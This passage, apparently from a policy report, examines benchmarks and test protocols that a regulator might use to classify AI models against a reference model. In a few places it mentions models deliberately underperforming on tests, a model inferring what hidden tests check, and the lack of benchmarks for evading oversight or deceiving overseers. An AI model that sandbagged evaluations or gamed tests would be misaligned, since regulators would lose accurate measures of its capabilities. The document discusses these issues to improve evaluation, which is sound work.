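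Each problem gives the name and inputs of a Python function and a short description of what it should do. The description might ask for the longest word in a sentence, or the earliest one if there is a tie. The model writes the function, and a program runs it in an isolated environment on unit tests, which are inputs with known correct outputs. There are 7.7 tests per problem on average, and the function has to pass them all. Chen and colleagues compare some of the problems to simple interview questions for software jobs, but they give no score for human programmers.

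A model may write a different function each time, so the score depends on how many attempts it gets. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. To estimate it, the tester generates *n* attempts at a problem, counts the number *c* that pass, and calculates

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts, picked at random from the *n*, all fail. Suppose a model makes five attempts at a problem and two pass. Then pass@1 is 1 − 3/5, or 40%. There are ten ways to pick three attempts from five, and only one consists of the three failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 1/10, or 90%. The benchmark score is the average pass@*k* over all 164 problems.

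Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut of calculating 1 − 0.6³ from the 40% success rate, which gives 78%, is biased. They used 200 attempts per problem to get stable estimates. When *k* is 1, the formula reduces to *c*/*n*, the ordinary success rate, so the average of three runs that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose is pass@1 with *n* equal to 3.

The choice of *k* can reverse a ranking. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) found that with one attempt per problem, ChatGPT solved 69.4% of HumanEval and Code Llama 34B, an open model from Meta, solved 52.0%. With 100 attempts, Code Llama was slightly ahead, 95.0% to 94.0%. The conditions weren't quite equal, because the researchers tried four settings for the randomness of Code Llama's output and only one for ChatGPT's. But if ChatGPT were the reference model, a provider that reported pass@100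 without saying so could make a much weaker coding model appear to match it.

### What stricter tests of HumanEval found

Liu and colleagues suspected that about seven tests per problem would let many faulty programs pass. In one example, ChatGPT had to write a program that returns the elements two lists share, in sorted order. The program sorted them correctly but then converted them to an unordered collection. The original tests didn't catch this error.

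A tool called EvalPlus was used to add more tests. For each problem, ChatGPT generated about 30 difficult inputs, and a program made many more by changing these slightly. This raised the average number of tests per problem to 764. For each input, EvalPlus compared the output of the tested model's function with that of a correct solution.

Scores fell for almost every model. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so about 20 of its 145 apparently correct solutions contained errors. ChatGPT's fell from 73.2% to 63.4%.

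The loss matters for a comparison with a reference model because it wasn't the same share for every model. Phind-CodeLlama, an open model trained for programming, lost only about four points. It solved three fewer problems than ChatGPT on the original tests and six more on the stricter ones. With ChatGPT as the reference model and HumanEval as the only benchmark, the extra tests would have changed Phind-CodeLlama's classification.

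This example is less clear-cut than Liu and colleagues suggest. The ranking changes when each model gives its single most likely answer, but in their results from random sampling, Phind was already ahead on the original tests, by 71.6% to 69.4%. So both the weak tests and the method of drawing answers from the models mattered.

They also found defects in 18 of the original reference solutions, or 11% of the problems. Ten had wrong logic, five failed on unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One solution, meant to check dates, was missing a bracket, so it applied the 30-day limit to every month and rejected 31 December. The tests decide the score, and none of the original tests for the date problem revealed the fault, so the defects don't mean that HumanEval marks 11% of problems wrongly. But anyone who generated new tests from the old solutions would copy their mistakes,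 so Liu and colleagues rewrote the solutions first.

Vague descriptions, by contrast, make some scores too low. If the description doesn't say what should happen with a negative number, a model's code can handle it sensibly and still fail. Even with perfect tests, a high score would show only that a model can write short, separate functions from a description, whereas most professional programming involves changing a large system that other people wrote.

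### SWE-bench Verified

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests AI models on real problems from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. Users of these projects report faults or request features in posts called issues, and developers submit code changes in pull requests.

The researchers started with about 90,000 pull requests. They kept those that the project had accepted and that both resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each change, and kept only cases where at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

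A task might consist of a complaint that a plotting library draws the legend twice when a chart has two axes, along with the library's full code at the time. The model must edit the code to fix the fault. On average, the project has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, and the developer's solution changed only 33 lines. To get credit, the model's edit must pass the tests that used to fail without breaking the task's other tests, which typically number 51.

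Much of the difficulty is finding the right lines of code. Anthropic's Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the tasks when given files from a simple keyword search, 4.8% when given the files that the developer had edited, and 5.9% when given only the edited parts and a few lines around them. HumanEval can't measure this skill, because each of its problems fits on one screen.

Models with similar totals can also differ in which tasks they solve. When Jimenez and colleagues gave two models the correct files, Claude 2 solved 110 tasks and SWE-Llama 13B, which they had trained, solved 91. If one of these were the reference model, comparing totals would treat the two as nearly equal, but Claude 2 solved only 42% of the tasks that SWE-Llama solved.

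*Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) lists overly specific tests, vague descriptions and complicated software set-ups as faults in the original SWE-bench. An overly specific test might require the exact wording of an error message that the issue never mentioned, so that a correct repair fails. OpenAI worked with the SWE-bench team on a corrected version of 500 tasks, SWE-bench Verified, but an OpenAI audit in February 2026 still found many faulty tests in it.

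Tests can be too weak as well as too strict. In about 60% of the original tasks, only one test checks the repair, and the others check that existing features still work. A model could therefore fix the one case that the test covers and leave the general fault in place, much as ChatGPT's faulty functions passed HumanEval. The 60% figure comes from the full set of tasks and may differ for the 500 verified ones.

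There is no ordinary human baseline. Developers have solved every task, but they usually knew the project well and had no fixed time limit. A high score shows that a model can find and fix bugs in established Python projects when someone has described the problem and good tests exist, but not that it can design new software, work in other languages or decide which bugs are worth fixing.

### MLE-bench

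MLE-bench tests whether an agent can build machine-learning models. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) built it from 75 past competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. In one competition, contestants had to predict how quickly the molecules in mRNA vaccines would break down.

The agent gets the competition's description and data, and in the standard set-up it has 24 hours on a machine with one graphics processor. It must write code, train a model and submit a file of predictions. It can check that the file's format is valid, but it doesn't learn its score. The rules forbid it from writing the predictions directly from its own knowledge, which would be a shortcut if it remembered the data.

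Chan and colleagues compare each submission with the final human results and award medals by Kaggle's rules. The top 40% of teams get at least a bronze medal in a competition with fewer than 250 teams, but only the top 10% do in one with 1,000 or more. The benchmark score is the percentage of attempts that earn any medal, so it already includes a comparison with humans. A score of 100% would be extraordinary, since only nine people have ever won medals in 75 Kaggle competitions.

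The comparison with people is approximate. Kaggle often keeps its test data secret, so Chan and colleagues usually had to make a new test set from part of the public training data. Agents can also use methods that didn't exist when the competition took place, but human contestants often had weeks or months to work on their entries.

An agent test measures both whether a model has good ideas and whether it can finish a job. GPT-4o produced a valid submission in 54.9% of its attempts and won a medal in 8.7%, while OpenAI's o1-preview produced a valid submission in 82.8% and won a medal in 16.9%. If GPT-4o had submitted valid files as often as o1-preview, and the same share of them had won medals as before, its medal rate would have been about 13%. So roughly half the gap between the two came from GPT-4o failing more often to submit a valid file. Agents overloaded the machine's memory, ran out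 of disk space and neglected to check their files, which a question-and-answer test would not reveal.

The result also depends on the scaffold, the program that feeds the model instructions and lets it use tools. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts with a scaffold made for Kaggle competitions, 4.4% with one general-purpose scaffold and 0.8% with another. Extra attempts also raise the score. GPT-4o won a medal in 17.0% of competitions when given six tries at each, matching o1-preview's result with one try.

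Since the competitions are public, Chan and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o was relying on solutions in its training data. When they rewrote the descriptions to make the competitions hard to recognise, GPT-4o's score went from 8.5% to 8.4%. They also found no link between how familiar the model was with a competition and how well it did. They don't rule out subtler effects, or a larger problem with later models.

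Running all 75 competitions once takes 1,800 hours of graphics-processor time. Hobbhahn and colleagues would therefore use the "lite" version, which takes 528 hours but is easier because it contains only the 22 low-complexity competitions. Chan and colleagues rated a competition as low-complexity if an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, excluding model training time. The lite version omits the 15 competitions that would take such an engineer more than ten hours, although measuring whether an agent can sustain work of that length is one of the main reasons to use an agent test.

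Even the full set covers only part of AI research. Kaggle supplies a clear problem, clean data and a fixed measure of success, which people in a research laboratory often have to work out for themselves.

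## Choosing which benchmarks go into the set

The six benchmarks are one possible set. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect the regulator, perhaps advised by a multi-disciplinary expert group, to choose its own and to replace benchmarks as they become less useful. They suggest that each benchmark should be generally accepted, unsaturated, publicly available and not too expensive to run, and should add to the coverage of the set. Some of these criteria conflict. For instance, a benchmark needs time to become accepted, and in that time models get better at it and its questions spread across the internet.

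### Acceptance, coverage and cost

Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest treating more than 100 citations, or regular use by AI companies to compare leading models, as signs that a benchmark is accepted. Selecting benchmarks this way protects providers from a classification that depends on an obscure test with unknown faults, but it also favours old benchmarks. By July 2025 the HumanEval paper had 5,561 citations and the MMLU-Pro paper had 516, yet Hobbhahn and colleagues consider it plausible that HumanEval no longer separates the leading models. They admit that such indicators are arbitrary and easy to cherry-pick, so they leave the final decision to the regulator.

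The same criterion favors tests of general capabilities over tests of specific failures or propensities. A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as inventing facts. The criterion therefore counts against most safety tests, even those that researchers cite often.

To meet the coverage criterion, a benchmark has to measure general capabilities or add skills that the rest of the set doesn't test. Otherwise a set could consist of several mathematics tests and miss a model that excels at something else. But somebody has to run every extra benchmark on every model and decide which skills are worth adding. The proposed set mostly tests science, mathematics and programming, so if a model's main strength was law or persuasion, its scores would probably not show it.

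As a rough guide to the cost criterion, a benchmark may be too expensive if running it through a public API (a paid connection to a model) costs more than $1,000, or if one skilled person needs more than three days to set it up and run it. These limits protect small providers and make it realistic to repeat the tests every six months.

The cost limits are easy to meet for question benchmarks but harder for agent benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so a $1,000 limit allows $2 per task. The lite version of MLE-bench needs 528 hours of GPU time, so it stays under $1,000 only if an hour costs less than about $1.90, not counting the cost of the model itself.

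For SWE-bench Verified, Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest a sample of 50 tasks, which raises the budget to $20 per task. In practice, the cost criterion mostly reduces the number of tasks used from a benchmark instead of excluding the benchmark. The reduction is largest for the agent benchmarks, which are the only ones in the set that test long stretches of independent work.

### The saturation rule and the scores of late 2026

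Hobbhahn and colleagues would count a benchmark as saturated when the three most capable models score within one percentage point of its ceiling, which is normally 100%.

This rule is so strict that it wouldn't retire GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 96% for the model, which was released in September 2026. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, which reports independent runs, lists it at 96.3% and 96.1% in two settings, followed by Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 95.3%. The highest score on LLM Reference's *GPQA* is 96.4%, from Epoch AI's October run of Gemini 4 Argon. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so a model within one point of 100% can miss at most one, and GPT-6 Astra missed seven or eight.

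Vals AI, a professional tester, marks the benchmark as saturated on its *GPQA Diamond* page and says it no longer runs the benchmark on new models. The top three scores on the page on 1 September 2026 were 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%. Gemini 3.7 Flash, in fifth place, was 1.5 points behind the leader, a difference of three questions.

The same calculation gives similar results for the other benchmarks. Recent first-hand scores for MMLU-Pro, MATH level 5 and HumanEval are scarce, so the table uses scores from the 33-model trial for these three. The best models have probably improved since then.

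| Benchmark | Leading score | Date | Most questions a model may miss under the rule | Questions the leader missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 81.3% | February 2025 | 120 | About 2,250 |
| GPQA Diamond | 96.3% | Autumn 2026 | 1 | About 7 |
| MATH level 5 | 95.2% | February 2025 | 13 | About 64 |
| HumanEval | 97.0% | February 2025 | 1 | About 5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% | February 2026 | 5 | About 96 |

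On these figures the rule wouldn't retire any of the five, not even HumanEval.

Errors in the answer key are the main reason the rule applies too late. According to LabIndex, a website that tracks AI benchmarks, Epoch AI estimates that about 8% of the GPQA Diamond questions, or about 16, may be invalid. A model that knew every valid answer and guessed on the other 16 would get about four of those right and score 94%. If the regulator set the ceiling there, the rule would apply once three models reached 93%, and all of Vals AI's top five have done so. With the ceiling left at 100%, the rule can apply only after three models have learned to give the wrong answers in the key.

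The leading models score a little above 94%. Either fewer than 8% of the questions are invalid, or the models have learned some of the answer key's mistakes, perhaps in training. Nobody knows the true ceiling to within a point or two, so a one-point margin is hard to apply. Hobbhahn and colleagues anticipate this and let the regulator lower the ceiling at its discretion, but to do this well, the regulator would first have to pay experts to check the questions.

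Such a check can find many errors. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Scores went up after the corrections, but the ranking of the models stayed broadly similar. This is mildly reassuring for a comparison with a reference model, which depends only on which model scores higher. It is less reassuring when scores are near the maximum, because a few bad questions can then account for the whole difference between two models.

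The rule is also based only on the three best models, although the regulator needs to separate models close to the threshold. If GPT-4o, which scores 43.9% on GPQA Diamond, were still the reference model, the benchmark would separate those models well even now, but it would be nearly useless with a reference model that scores 94%. A better rule would compare the gap between the scores of models just above and just below the reference model with the chance error in those scores.

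### How SWE-bench Verified lost its standing

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped supporting it 18 months later. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and that the company wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark were limiting progress.

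OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow, requiring details that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, one task asks for a change to a program that draws diagrams of code. Its tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the task never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide, checking for features that the description left out. One task describes a single fault in a mathematics library, but its tests cover three.

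These percentages apply only to the tasks that o3 didn't solve reliably, but the faulty tasks among them limit scores on the whole benchmark. They number about 82 of 500, or 16%, so a model that solved everything else would score about 84%. The leading model, 19 points short of 100%, was therefore only about three points short of this practical ceiling. The audit didn't cover the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably, some of which may have tests that are too weak.

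Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* is now labeled "Flawed". Epoch had earlier estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%, well below what OpenAI's count implies. Three software developers had reviewed every task before the benchmark's release, so a regulator can't assume that a careful initial check will find most of the faults.

### How long a hard benchmark lasts

SWE-bench Verified lasted a year and a half before its main sponsor dropped it, and GPQA Diamond lasted about three years before Vals AI dropped it. Harder benchmarks don't necessarily last longer. Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, its set of research-level problems, in July 2025. By September 2026, 14 months later, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected version, according to OpenAI's table.

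Regulators have been slower than this. Eight months passed between the trial's results and the proposal's publication, and the Commission still hasn't revised the compute threshold. If a delegated act named the benchmarks, some could be out of date before it took effect. It would be safer for the act to set the criteria and leave the list to the AI Office, which could then keep to the six-monthly review. The Office would also need replacement benchmarks ready, along with the reference model's scores on them, but a benchmark only a few months old may not have 100 citations yet.

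One failed benchmark would affect a much larger set less. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks used in its index, including GPQA Diamond, MATH level 5, SWE-bench Verified and both the old and the corrected FrontierMath. Old benchmarks remain useful there because they still separate weaker models. But running 59 benchmarks would cost any provider far more than Hobbhahn and colleagues have in mind.

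### Public questions and hidden ones

Hobbhahn and colleagues want every question in the set to be public if providers will test their own models. A provider could then find out before release whether its model is likely to qualify, and outsiders could check the result. The drawback is contamination, in which test questions or their answers end up in a model's training data. This can happen unintentionally, because developers train on much of the public internet.

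OpenAI looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about each SWE-bench Verified task. GPT-5 was given the correct solution and had 15 turns to find out how much the other model had memorized. Each of the three reproduced details it could hardly have guessed for at least some tasks. For one task, Gemini 3 Flash produced the exact code change from the task's ID alone. Because GPT-5 could have leaked the answers, another model checked for leaks, and people reviewed the strongest cases.

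What a model remembers from training can raise its score. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, worth six points on the benchmark. In one of them, the tests required a setting that wasn't in the task description. The model's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced this setting and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

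Contamination affects the comparison with a reference model only when it raises some models' scores more than others. A public benchmark has had more time to leak into the training data of newer models, so comparing them with an older reference model would make them look relatively stronger than they are. A developer that carefully removes test questions from its training data will also get lower scores than a careless rival with an equally good model, and so might avoid the extra duties.

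As a remedy, Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest hidden test sets, which the regulator could offer through an API without releasing the questions. A provider could then no longer calculate its own composite score, and would have to submit its model and wait for the result. The regulator would have to do more of the testing, and outside experts couldn't check for errors in the answer key. The questions might not stay hidden for long either, since a regulator testing a closed model normally sends them to the provider's servers.

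Who pays for a private benchmark also matters. According to the software company Vellum, Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI paid for developing FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. A regulator couldn't use a benchmark on those terms to compare OpenAI's models with anyone else's.

Evidence from GPQA Diamond suggests that self-assessment can be accurate. Epoch AI compared developers' reported scores with its own. Google had reported 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Epoch measured 84.8%. Mistral had reported 48.6% for one version of Mistral Large, and Epoch measured 51.3%. Neither difference exceeds one standard error. But the comparison covers only one model per company, and these companies were publishing scores to attract customers, whereas a provider that wants to stay below a legal threshold has an incentive to report low scores.

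The regulator could publish one set of questions and keep a second set, of the same kind and difficulty, secret. Providers would use the public set to estimate how their models compare with the reference model, and the regulator would run the secret set on the reference model and on models near the threshold. A model that did much better on the public questions than on the secret ones would probably have seen the public ones in training, while a model that did much worse on them might be underperforming on purpose.

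### What general benchmarks leave out

Even a set of unsaturated, uncontaminated benchmarks may not test the abilities that worry regulators most. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap by comparing 194,955 benchmark questions with the 13 capabilities and nine propensities in the EU's Code of Practice.

The researchers reviewed the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, and chose five benchmarks that these companies use, plus a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand. The researchers then tested three language models on this sample and used the one whose labels best matched the experts', Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label all the questions.

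On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested a model's tendency to make things up, and 31.2% tested for unreliable performance. A question could count towards more than one category. Only 31 questions tested offensive cyber capabilities, 17 tested knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and five tested autonomy. None tested whether a model can evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research.

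MMLU supplies 115,700 of the questions, about eight times as many as the 13,937 that the MMLU-Pro developers started from, probably because the download includes practice questions. Prandi and colleagues also count a wrong answer to a factual question as a sign of making things up, which is why that category is so large. The hand-labelled sample of 597 questions is too small to show whether Gemini can recognise the rare categories. If 17 in 194,955 questions are about weapons, a sample that size would probably contain none.

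The study also used none of the six proposed benchmarks. It included MMLU, which MMLU-Pro is based on, but left out HumanEval because coding accuracy seemed to have little to do with safety. The zero for AI research wouldn't apply to a set that includes MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning engineering, and SWE-bench Verified would add tests of tool use. But much of the gap would remain, because none of the six benchmarks measures whether a model can deceive its overseers, manipulate people or attack a computer network.

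Whether a benchmark set needs to test for dangerous abilities depends on what the set is for. Prandi and colleagues ask whether benchmarks can show that a provider has assessed its model's risks, a duty that begins after classification. Comparing models with a reference model only determines which providers have that duty. The benchmarks used for this comparison can leave out dangerous abilities as long as those abilities come with general ability, because the regulator will still catch the dangerous models by testing general ability.

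### A specialised model that general tests would miss

ESM3, a family of AI models for designing proteins, may be a case where the two differ. It works with a protein's sequence of building blocks, its three-dimensional structure and its function, and can fill in whichever of these is missing. It doesn't answer questions in human language, so it can't be tested on MMLU-Pro.

In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that EU law should cover ESM3. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from intention to release, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. Anyone can download the smallest version of the model, while its developer filters requests to the larger ones.

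The law makes it difficult to classify ESM3 as a model with systemic risk. A model has to be general-purpose before it can have systemic risk, and under the Commission's guidelines, a general-purpose model is normally one that can generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 is also below the 10^25 compute threshold. However, Annex XIII of the Act lists biological sequences among the types of input and output that the Commission may consider. Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission read "general-purpose" more broadly, classify ESM3 under Article 51(1)(b), and revise the guidelines. They also discuss amending the Act so that a model can have systemic risk without being general-purpose, and using export controls instead.

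The evidence of danger is weaker than the legal analysis. Qureshi and colleagues rated the seven steps using their own judgement, without experiments, and they acknowledge that getting materials and laboratory access remains hard. They also cite researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real risk. But the case shows a limit of the method, however dangerous ESM3 turns out to be. Adding a protein-design benchmark to the set wouldn't remove that limit, because a model that scored 100% on it and zero on everything else would still have a low composite score.

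### Adding a second trigger

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a companion study for the JRC, accepts that general tests aren't enough and proposes two triggers for classification. One is high general capability, measured with a benchmark set like the one above. The other is a demonstrated tendency to cause specific harms, measured with safety benchmarks. Vanschoren also wrote the reference-model proposal with two co-authors, so the study supplements that method rather than competing with it.

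To limit the cost, the testing would have two stages. All general-purpose models would first take the cheap capability tests and some quick tests for manipulation and loss of control. Those that did well on the capability tests would then take detailed safety tests, for example on cyberattacks or biological weapons. Any model meant for a high-risk field, such as medical diagnosis or critical infrastructure, would also take the detailed tests, whatever its general ability. Most other models would be exempt from them unless the quick tests revealed a problem.

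This would catch some models that a comparison with a reference model misses, such as a mediocre chatbot that readily helps with cyberattacks. It might not catch ESM3, because the first stage is for general-purpose models and the quick tests may involve simulated conversations, which a protein model can't hold. The exception for high-risk fields might apply, but it depends on the intended use, and the worry about a freely available model is that somebody will use it for something else.

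Safety benchmarks are also less mature. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations, but many are very narrow, and many use questions that AI models wrote, which can be unreliable. Tests for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. AI Luminate, one of the broader frameworks, covers 12 kinds of hazard with a mix of public and private prompts, and many models fail more than 10% of the time.

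A reference model can't be used in the same way to set a threshold for that failure rate. Under the Act, the most advanced models are the standard for general ability. The Act gives no such standard for harmful tendencies, and matching the most advanced models there could simply mean being as safe as they are. The second trigger would need a threshold based on how much harm is acceptable. Vanschoren would leave the minimum capability score and the warning signs to a group of experts, but doesn't propose a failure rate at which a model should be classified.

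## Running the tests so that two models' scores can be compared

A benchmark score depends on both the model and how the tester runs the benchmark. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore want the regulator to write exact instructions and, where appropriate, supply the code. For the four benchmarks in the trial, the prompt contains no worked examples, the model reasons step by step before it answers, and the temperature is 1. The tester runs MMLU-Pro once and averages three runs of each of the other three.

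Many older test set-ups put a few worked examples in the prompt to show the model what to do. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that such examples consistently made the R1 model's answers worse, so the company removed them from the MMLU-Pro prompts. Removing them for one model but not the other would make the scores hard to compare. Published scores are also hard to compare, because most of the best MMLU-Pro results come from elaborate set-ups, such as giving 32 worked examples and taking the best of eight attempts.

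Step-by-step reasoning matters more, because it raised GPT-4o's MMLU-Pro score by 19 points. If a regulator let GPT-4o answer directly and every other model reason first, the trial's formula would lower the threshold by about 0.5, and at least four more models would pass.

Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. At 0 the model always picks the most likely next token, and at 1 it samples tokens according to the probabilities it assigns them. DeepSeek found that its reasoning models repeated themselves more and gave less stable results at 0, so it used 0.6. A regulator that tested every model at 0 would seem to treat them equally but could lower the scores of those that reason at length. At 1, answers vary from run to run, so the protocol averages three runs on the smaller benchmarks.

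### How a token limit put DeepSeek-R1 near the bottom

The protocol doesn't specify a token limit, although R1 ranked 31st of 33 in the trial because it ran out of tokens. DeepSeek allowed R1 up to 32,768 tokens per answer and got very different results.

| Benchmark | R1 in the trial | R1 in DeepSeek's tests | GPT-4o in the trial | GPT-4o in DeepSeek's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 49.9% | 84.0% | 73.5% | 72.6% |
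| GPQA Diamond | 7.1% | 71.5% | 43.9% | 49.9% |
| MATH | 26.5% (level 5) | 97.3% (MATH-500) | 47.6% (level 5) | 74.6% (MATH-500) |
| HumanEval | 22.6% | Not reported | 90.2% | Not reported |

MATH-500 contains 500 MATH problems from all five levels, so it is easier than level 5 alone. R1 missed 13 or 14 of them. Roughly 130 of the 500 should be level 5 problems, so even if every miss was at level 5, R1 solved about 90% of the level 5 problems.

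With these scores, R1 would pass the GPT-4o threshold even if it failed every HumanEval problem. In that case, the trial's formula would give it a composite score of about 1.3. GPT-4o scored 0.993, and R1's actual score was −2.658. If R1 matched GPT-4o on HumanEval, it would score about 3.1, level with the best model in the trial.

DeepSeek had an interest in making R1 look good, and it used a different temperature and different prompts from the trial. But GPT-4o did better on GPQA Diamond in DeepSeek's tests than in the trial, so DeepSeek didn't create R1's lead by underrating GPT-4o. The token limit is also enough to explain the gap. If R1 correctly answered 71.5% of the questions it finished, a score of 7.1% means it finished only about a tenth of all the questions.

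Screening models on MMLU-Pro first would have hidden the mistake. R1 scored 49.9%, below the suggested cut-off of 65%, so the regulator would have dropped it without running GPQA Diamond. That 49.9% looks like the score of an ordinary weak model. R1's GPQA Diamond score shows that something went wrong, because it is far below what guessing would give.

### Other scores that look wrong

The same thing probably happened to QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, which came 32nd. It scored 1.5% on GPQA Diamond in the trial and 54.5% in DeepSeek's tests, where it also solved 90.6% of MATH-500. With those results and its HumanEval score from the trial, it would need only about 54% on MMLU-Pro to match GPT-4o. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model from the same company, scored 56.6%. So the trial probably misclassified two models because of how it ran them.

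Five of the 33 models (R1, QwQ, Llama 3.1 8B and both Llama 2 models) scored worse than random guessing would on at least one multiple-choice benchmark. Llama 2 13B scored exactly zero on MMLU-Pro, MATH level 5 and HumanEval, which suggests that the run failed or that the scoring program couldn't read its answers.

Both Llama 2 models have a GPQA Diamond score of 39.3%, which is also the average of the other 31 models, so these scores are almost certainly among the imputed results. Filling in an average wouldn't explain Llama 2 7B's 73.3% on MATH level 5, where the other models average about 44%. Llama 3 8B's 47.7% on MATH level 5 is also suspicious, because it is slightly above GPT-4o's score and far above the 25.5% of the larger Llama 3 70B.

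Most of these models are far from the threshold, so errors in their scores matter less than errors in R1's. An error in the reference model's score would matter more, because it would move the threshold for every model. If GPT-4o had scored 49.9% on GPQA Diamond in the trial, as it did in DeepSeek's tests, its composite score would have been about 1.19, and Qwen2.5-72B would have failed unless its own score had also risen.

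### Choosing a token limit

Giving both models the same token limit doesn't make their scores comparable, because they need different numbers of tokens to answer. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) found that Microsoft's Phi-4 used about 380 tokens per answer on average, while Phi-4-reasoning used about 6,070. A limit of 1,024 tokens cut Phi-4-reasoning's score from 72.2% to 53.5%, while the scores of models that don't reason at length stayed fairly stable.

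*Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) tested four open models with limits from 64 to 4,096 tokens and counted unfinished answers as wrong. On GPQA Diamond with a 512-token limit, Llama 3 8B scored 21.2% and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B scored 13.6%. With 1,024 tokens, the 70B model had the highest score of the four, at 40.9%. If Llama 3 8B were the reference model, doubling the limit would change the 70B model's result from a fail to a pass.

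Even with a limit of 4,096 tokens, Qwen3 32B left 59.7% of the GPQA Diamond questions unfinished, compared with 0.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. Scoring only the finished answers wouldn't correct for this fairly, because the questions a model finishes tend to be easier for it.

A better method is to raise the token limit until the scores stop changing. In one test in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising it from 256 to 1,024 corrected 197 of 512 answers and made no correct answers wrong. In another, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 left 99.47% of 1,319 answers the same and added only about three tokens per answer on average. A high limit therefore needn't add much computation, since a model that finishes early doesn't use the rest. The regulator could require that nearly all answers from both models be complete and publish the share that aren't, which would have exposed the R1 failure immediately.

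### Tools for agent tests

SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench also need a scaffold, often called a harness, which controls what the model remembers and which tools it has. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest a bash tool for entering commands, a Python tool, and an edit tool that changes part of a file without rewriting the whole file. If only one model had the edit tool, that model would have an advantage on SWE-bench Verified, where a fix may be a small change to a large file.

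Under the proposal, the test set-up should be one that any developer could reasonably be expected to have. It should not be tailored to the benchmark or badly understate what models can do. Inspect, an open-source testing framework from the UK government, already supports most of the proposed benchmarks, but its basic agent lacks a robust edit tool, so the regulator would have to add one.

The method doesn't require the best possible harness, because it only needs to find relative differences between models. This argument works if a better harness helps all models about equally, but some evidence suggests otherwise. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared 66 configurations of models, harnesses and benchmarks and found that the ranking of the models changed with the setting. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also found that changing the harness can reverse the ranking on a single benchmark.

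*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found more stable rankings. It ran Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code in Anthropic's harness, in each provider's own harness and in an open-source one, and the models ranked in the same order in all three setups. The harness affected average scores more than the best of three attempts, which matters here because the protocol uses averages. But this result gives a regulator little evidence about how stable the order would be for two nearly equal models.

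If GPT-4o is the reference model, the choice of harness could change the threshold substantially. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists its score on SWE-bench Verified as 23.2% with the SWE-agent harness and 38.8% with Agentless. These figures come from different sources, so the harness may not explain the whole gap. Still, a new model that solved 30% of the tasks would meet a threshold set at the first score but not one set at the second.

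### Equal settings or each model's best settings

The problem remains with the newest models. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the model has to work out. It isn't in the proposed set, but the gap between the two scores shows how large the effect can be.

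At low reasoning effort, Astra scored 17.5% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 98.0% with its Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for every provider and lets the model carry forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features to keep the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to condense long conversations.

ARC Prize publishes both scores and treats them as measuring different things. The Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the adapter measures how well a model does with the features its provider designed for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two are easy to mix. Many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

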